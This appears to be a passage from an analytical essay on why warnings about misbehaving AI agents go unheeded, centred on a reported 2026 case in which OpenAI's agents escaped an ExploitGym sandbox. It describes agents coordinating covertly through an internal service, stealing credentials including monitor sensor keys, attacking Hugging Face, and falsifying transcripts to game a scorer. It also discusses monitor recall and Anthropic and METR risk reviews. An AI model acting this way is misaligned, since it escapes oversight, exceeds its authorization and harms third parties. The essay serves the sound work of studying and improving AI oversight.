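AI developers can test many reforms on old data, without waiting fifty years for one result as Israel did. Before lowering a threshold, a team can apply it to the last six months of transcripts and count the extra false alerts and the extra known incidents it would have caught. To test a devil's advocate, the team could have an agent argue for the guilty explanation on 1,000 old alerts with known answers, then compare the number of errors it corrects with the number it introduces. In the triage study described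 earlier, the agent that challenged the investigator never changed the outcome when the investigator wanted to dismiss an attack.

Reruns also make the evidence less ambiguous. Anthropic first described its intrusions as closer to operational failures, because the agents kept writing that they were in a simulation. Investigators then restarted the runs from various points and changed what the agents could see. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the edited evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the reasoning had been biased. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat was bluffing in the spring of 1973, and they cannot rerun events to find out.

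Another set of reruns showed that an apparent success was a near miss. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but it kept going on most of the reruns. A reviewer who saw only the original log could have concluded that Anthropic had a safeguard it didn't really have.

Betts's point about worst-case planning is weaker here too, because pausing an agent is less disruptive than mobilizing an army, though it still disrupts work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the intrusions, and some for longer. Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which will presumably produce more false alerts.

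Other parts of Betts's argument apply almost unchanged. A replay can test a threshold only against misbehavior that someone has already found, and an agent that suspects a test may not repeat what it did. Reforms decay in software as well. In April, Anthropic said it regularly changed the filters in its second stage without measuring the effect on recall, so a good test result could be out of date within weeks. Rerunning the planted cases after every change, as programmers do with ordinary software tests, would solve this problem and takes little effort. But it can't make a manager with a release date believe an unwelcome warning. Betts thought most failures happened when decision-makers received warnings, and nothing about transcripts suggests he was wrong.

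### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders who judge a developer's monitoring face all these difficulties with less information. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. It based this rating partly on the claim that its monitoring would probably detect an agent trying something serious.

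Anthropic had set out one version of this reasoning in April. If an agent decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to misbehave, the chance that it does so exactly once is at most about 37 percent, whatever its rate of misbehavior. It is more likely to misbehave either never or at least twice. Repeated attempts give the monitor several chances to catch the agent. A monitor that catches 70 percent of attempts would catch at least one of two 91 percent of the time.

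The second step is weaker than the first because it assumes the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor cannot recognize a certain kind of misbehavior, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi makes the more practical objection that Anthropic noticed its intrusions only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI.

On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were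 one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because safety that rests on limited capabilities shrinks with every stronger model, and by METR's account the monitoring may not reveal when that safety is gone. The review was fairly light, however. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors, so they question the quality of the evidence but did not measure how much the monitors miss.

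METR had relied on an absence of known incidents before. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew then that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during an evaluation in January. METR's statement about public use was correct, since the break-in happened before release, but the model's overall record was worse than it seemed.

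Anthropic's response to the October review was mostly procedural. It could have vetoed or redacted the text but did neither. Its comments led METR to clarify some wording and improve part of its methodology, but not to change any conclusion. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

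Such access would let outsiders plant test cases and inspect dismissals instead of reading about them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that evaluators working inside a developer test six claims, beginning with the claims that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they can be trusted. A developer could fail any of these tests without an alert appearing on its dashboard.

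A reviewer with better access can still produce results that others can't check. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A British parliamentary committee asked about redactions in METR's related report on research at Anthropic. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

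## A worked case: OpenAI's agents from May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem three times before the break-in, starting about six weeks earlier. Nearly everything known about what the staff decided comes from OpenAI itself, mainly its technical report of 26 August and a post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

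The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox and should have had no internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks. Agents could download software packages through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service, and they misused it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

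The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they believed a scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message asking other agents for help | |
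| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw message-board use and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert on the 27th; on-call staff let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the compromise on the 5th, rebuilt the service, resumed evaluations on the 7th |
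| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert; staff began stopping the runs that day |
| 20–21 July | | Linked the agents to the break-in and announced it |

### Late May: notes between agents

The first message was a fairly harmless request from an agent in a training run that couldn't find a file it needed. It read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents on the internet when they shouldn't have been.

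OpenAI hasn't named the team or described what it decided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, interprets the episode as a decision not to intervene, stop the work or tell anyone senior. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI let the evaluation run. Both go a little beyond OpenAI's account, which mentions no decision and places the early message-board activity in training runs. The leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't know about the board, so the warning hadn't been escalated to them, perhaps because the team didn't think it was serious.

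OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, so messages between agents would not have looked strange in themselves. But these agents were supposed to be isolated, and any message between them, even a polite one, showed that the isolation had failed. A reviewer could have established this without interpreting the agents' intentions.

For part of the 46 days between 26 May and the first code execution at Hugging Face, OpenAI was unintentionally training its agents to do more of what the team had seen. OpenAI later found that in one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. Agents also probed the systems around them more often, and some earned rewards for results they got that way.

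### 27 June: a correct diagnosis

On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later, on 11 July, the agents first ran code on a Hugging Face server.

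This was a failure of review. The tool worked, and the responders identified both the run and the improvised message board, but they apparently missed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. Staff discovered that access only on 5 July.

OpenAI hasn't given the on-call staff's reasons. The most likely explanation is that they saw the scan as part of the exercise, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. It would have been useful to check whether the test's designers had meant the agents to scan that network, because scanning the developer's own systems goes beyond the task of attacking an assigned target.

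A rough calculation suggests that a pause was worthwhile. Suppose stopping the run for a day would have cost $100,000 and an attack on another company would have cost $10 million. Pausing would then have been cheaper if the chance of an attack was above about 1 percent. The agents had already got around two of the limits on them, so a lower estimate is hard to defend, though this is easier to see now than it was on the day.

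### 5 July: fixing the software

The next alert came only because heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs that the agents had taken control of Artifactory. If the agents had used it less heavily, the compromise might have lasted longer.

The responders handled the technical side well. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which would have reassured anyone who was checking. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

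The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and started a new message board that afternoon. The rebuild had wiped the old one, but the model responsible for most of this activity had been trained while the old board existed and was working on the same kinds of impossible task. Three failed attempts were weak evidence about what thousands of persistent agents would manage in several days.

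OpenAI's leaders had treated the incident as a software fault, but it was also evidence about how the agents behaved. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The warning failed because nobody combined the three findings. All three involved the same service, so searching past incidents for "Artifactory" might have connected them.

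OpenAI made a similar mistake about the break-in itself. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Each of the three findings was serious by itself, and people investigated at least two of them, so "scattered weak signals" describes this case poorly. OpenAI's technical report gives no count of the other alerts responders handled in those weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much noise there was.

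### From one message to 700 attackers

The new board grew much faster than the old one. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and that over 50 of them joined the main board within hours of its first message. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, over 90 percent of the agents already established on the board quickly joined in.

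Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then helped anyway, though a few refused. Informants uncovered many of the terrorist plots that Dahl studied. An agent that refuses to join an attack could act as an informant too, if it had a simple way to alert a person. Developers should probably test such a channel first, since an agent that reports every oddity would add to the false alerts.

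Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Eleven days before the announcement, OpenAI had found that its agents had taken over one of its own systems, but apparently nobody there thought to ask whether the automated attacker might be theirs.

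### 19 July: five and a half hours

The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents was for unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders acted on it, but slowly.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert | |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of an underlying machine | 3 h 56 min |
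| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned hacking challenge | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 h 34 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after the agent created it.

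For those hours, the warning was lost at the action stage. Responders did not know at first that the alert was related to ExploitGym, and OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would not have helped them identify which run to pause. The remedy is to stop a whole class of work at once, such as every hacking evaluation, and then look for the run that caused the alert. OpenAI is now building tools to do this.

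The alert also came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Nothing suggests the agents chose these days, and OpenAI hasn't said whether staffing slowed its response. But Pearl Harbor was attacked on a Sunday, and the attacks of 1973 and 2023 came on Jewish holidays, so a plan for responding to alerts should assume the alerts will arrive when few people are at work.

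On 20 July, responders linked the agents' activity to the attack on Hugging Face through Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

### The monitors that were not running

All of these alerts came from security tools that watch telemetry, not from monitors that read the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but it acknowledges that they did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The near-complete coverage it reported in March applied only to internal coding agents.

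OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, because the filter would distort the measurement, but not to leave out a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person.

The monitors would have had plenty to read. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on.

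OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, and there is good reason to believe some version of this. A monitor that recognized the behavior in only one agent in ten would still have had a 99.5 percent chance of flagging at least one of the first 50 agents on the board, if its misses were independent. The misbehavior also wasn't rare. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were 4 percent of the total. With 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, a monitor would have produced about 1,080 real alerts and 290 false ones, a far better ratio than in ordinary traffic.

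The 1 percent false-positive rate is the weakest assumption in that estimate. Agents in a hacking test routinely write about breaking into systems, so a monitor might flag 10 percent of the harmless runs, which would mean about 2,900 false alerts. OpenAI has published no false-alarm figure for its retrospective test.

OpenAI also knew before that test what the monitor had to find, and it says that for its retrospective reviews it improved the monitor's recall on the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. It doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the monitor it now uses, or how the June version would have performed. Running the unchanged June version on the transcripts of 7 and 8 July would be more informative.

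Even a page "more than a day before" could have come late. Data first left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page at 04:00 on 10 July would fit the claim. By then the agents had been on the internet for two days, and nearly 20 hours earlier they had broken into another outside system, a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. An earlier page is possible, since the board started on 8 July, but OpenAI hasn't given a time.

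Paging someone also does not guarantee that they will stop the run. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the company received a correct alert, investigated it and let the run continue. Even under the 30-minute rule, someone who thinks scanning is normal in a hacking test could call such an alert a false positive. The rule would work better if "false positive" meant that the activity was within the limits of the task, not merely that it was typical of such agents.

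OpenAI also tested a different safeguard, its coding product's "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. Auto-review was designed for customers and not for this incident, so hindsight probably influenced it less, which makes these results better evidence in one way. It can also block an action instead of reporting it afterwards. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for this safeguard either.

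### An outside investigation with a narrow scope

OpenAI asked METR to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. Their account of the agents is detailed and often unflattering, but it covers little of the warning failure. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the observation in late May and the alert of 19 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within those dates, but the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

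So no outsider has published a check of who knew what in May and June. The inquiries into Pearl Harbor and 11 September could demand documents and question officials under oath. METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues say they know of no important redactions beyond those they mention. They also say the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

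The investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI analysts, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left out a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The headline numbers are probably sound, because the message board survives as a record, but descriptions of particular agents' motives deserve more caution.

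The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of them. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did this only in small experiments aimed at the automated scorer. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs, but neither account explains the difference.

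### What critics add

The strongest criticism concerns an even earlier warning. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article in The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees say no extra safeguards followed.

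If that account is right, somebody had identified the gap in coverage before any agent used it, and the people with the power to act did not act on the warning, which fits the pattern Betts described. These two had named a specific gap, which is harder to set aside than a general worry about monitoring, since any large company has employees who think it should be more careful. OpenAI also already had monitors that it could have extended to cover the gap.

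*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needs to improve faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, blamed poor security and careless training, and said that other AI companies are not much better. The AI critic Gary Marcus wants OpenAI's management replaced (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026), though that is a judgment on the reporting, not further evidence.

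Other critics object to what OpenAI left out. Mowshowitz points out that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, which readers would need to understand the decision of 27 June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it also omits the prompt the agents received. OpenAI also describes the early signals differently in its two publications, writing in the technical report that they "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the post that they "should have".

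*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so more information may come out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter about their dismissals in October, and that OpenAI answered with a memo and a public statement. The headline describes the three as safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Voluntary accounts could become harder to get, because employees who are thinking of raising a concern will have noticed the dismissals, whatever the grounds for them.

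### What OpenAI changed

Several of OpenAI's reforms address the points where its warnings failed. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, a rule that would have covered the July evaluations. It is also writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate. The list includes unauthorized coordination between agents, so it would have applied to what the team saw in May. OpenAI also plans to specify who can stop a run and who must approve a restart, a question that mattered on 7 July.

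Some of these reforms are still only planned. They also deal more with new alerts than with connecting them to old ones, although OpenAI intends to bring its incident response under one process. Anyone deciding whether to restart an evaluation should have to read about every earlier incident involving the same service or model.

OpenAI has accepted delays to its own work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused training of models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible, which addresses the cause of the problem as well as its detection. That training should grade only what agents do, so that their written reasoning stays useful to monitors.

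### Beside the historical cases

| Stage | OpenAI in 2026 | Closest historical case | What has no precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Saved transcripts that no monitor of reasoning was reading | Japanese naval messages that the Americans held in 1941 and translated in 1945 | The attackers' reasoning was in the defender's own files, in English |
| Review | On-call staff let the run of 27 June continue | Israeli intelligence took the build-up of 1973 for exercises | A real exercise turned into an attack that nobody had planned |
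| Combination | Leaders on 5 July didn't know what other staff had found | The separate leads at the CIA and FBI in 2001 | None |
| Escalation | The observation in May didn't reach those leaders | V.'s warnings stopped at the Gaza Division in 2023 | None |
| Action | More than five hours from alert to first stop | Israel mobilized too late on the last morning in 1973 | The defender could switch the attackers off |

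The failures in the middle of the table, where people had information but didn't combine it or pass it on, are the most familiar. A better monitor would do less to prevent these than the other failures in the table.

In 1973 Egypt used exercises to hide an attack it had already decided on, so an Israeli analyst who asked "exercise or attack?" was asking the right question. On 27 June 2026 the correct answer to that question was "exercise". The agents had no plan to attack Hugging Face, and they didn't find the credentials that made an attack possible until 10 July. Responders could have been right about the agents' intentions and still wrong to let the run continue, because the agents had already left the environment in which the exercise was safe.
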